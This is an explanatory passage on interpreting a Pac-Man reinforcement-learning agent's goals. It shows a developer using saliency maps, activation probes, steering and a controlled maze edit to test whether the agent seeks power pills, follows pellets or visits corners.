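**Saliency maps.** The developer makes a SARFA map for each of the 50 junctions, and the power pill is bright in 35 of them. This suggests that the agent responds to the pill, but the pill might be bright only because it is close to Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues' maps mostly highlighted Pac-Man's surroundings for all three of their agents, including the one rewarded only for power pills. She therefore checks ordinary pellets at the same distance and finds that they are bright in only 12 maps.

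The agent seems to treat power pills differently from pellets, but the saliency maps don't show that it seeks them out. Hiding the pill also produces a frame that may be unlike those the network was trained on. If the pill had been dark in every map, the agent could still have been seeking power pills from memory of their locations.

To train a probe, the developer labels each recorded state with the power pill that the agent eats next. A probe trained on the network's activations predicts the pill correctly 85 per cent of the time in new games, compared with 60 per cent for a probe trained on the raw screen. The network apparently contains information about where the agent is going.

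An agent that followed a fixed route would also contain information about the next power pill, because the route determines which pill comes next. To test whether the agent uses this information, the developer adds the probe's weights for a different pill to the agent's activations. The agent turns towards that pill in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 15 per cent when she adds random weights. It evidently decides where to go using something the probe can detect. But each pill has its own corner, so the probe may have learned to identify corners rather than pills.

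All three methods have made it less likely that the agent is just following pellets. To separate power pills from corners, the developer needs to edit the game. She moves one power pill from its corner to an empty corridor in the middle of the maze and starts Pac-Man halfway between the two places. She writes down what each explanation predicts before she runs the agent:

| If the agent | It should |
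|---|---|
| Seeks power pills | Go to the empty corridor |
| Follows pellets | Go wherever there are most pellets |
| Visits corners | Go to the corner where the pill used to be |

She needs to run this test from many starting positions and with each of the power pills, because an agent that follows pellets will sometimes enter the corridor by chance. If the agent goes to neither place, it may have learned to use power pills only when ghosts are close, and she would have to repeat the test with ghosts nearby.
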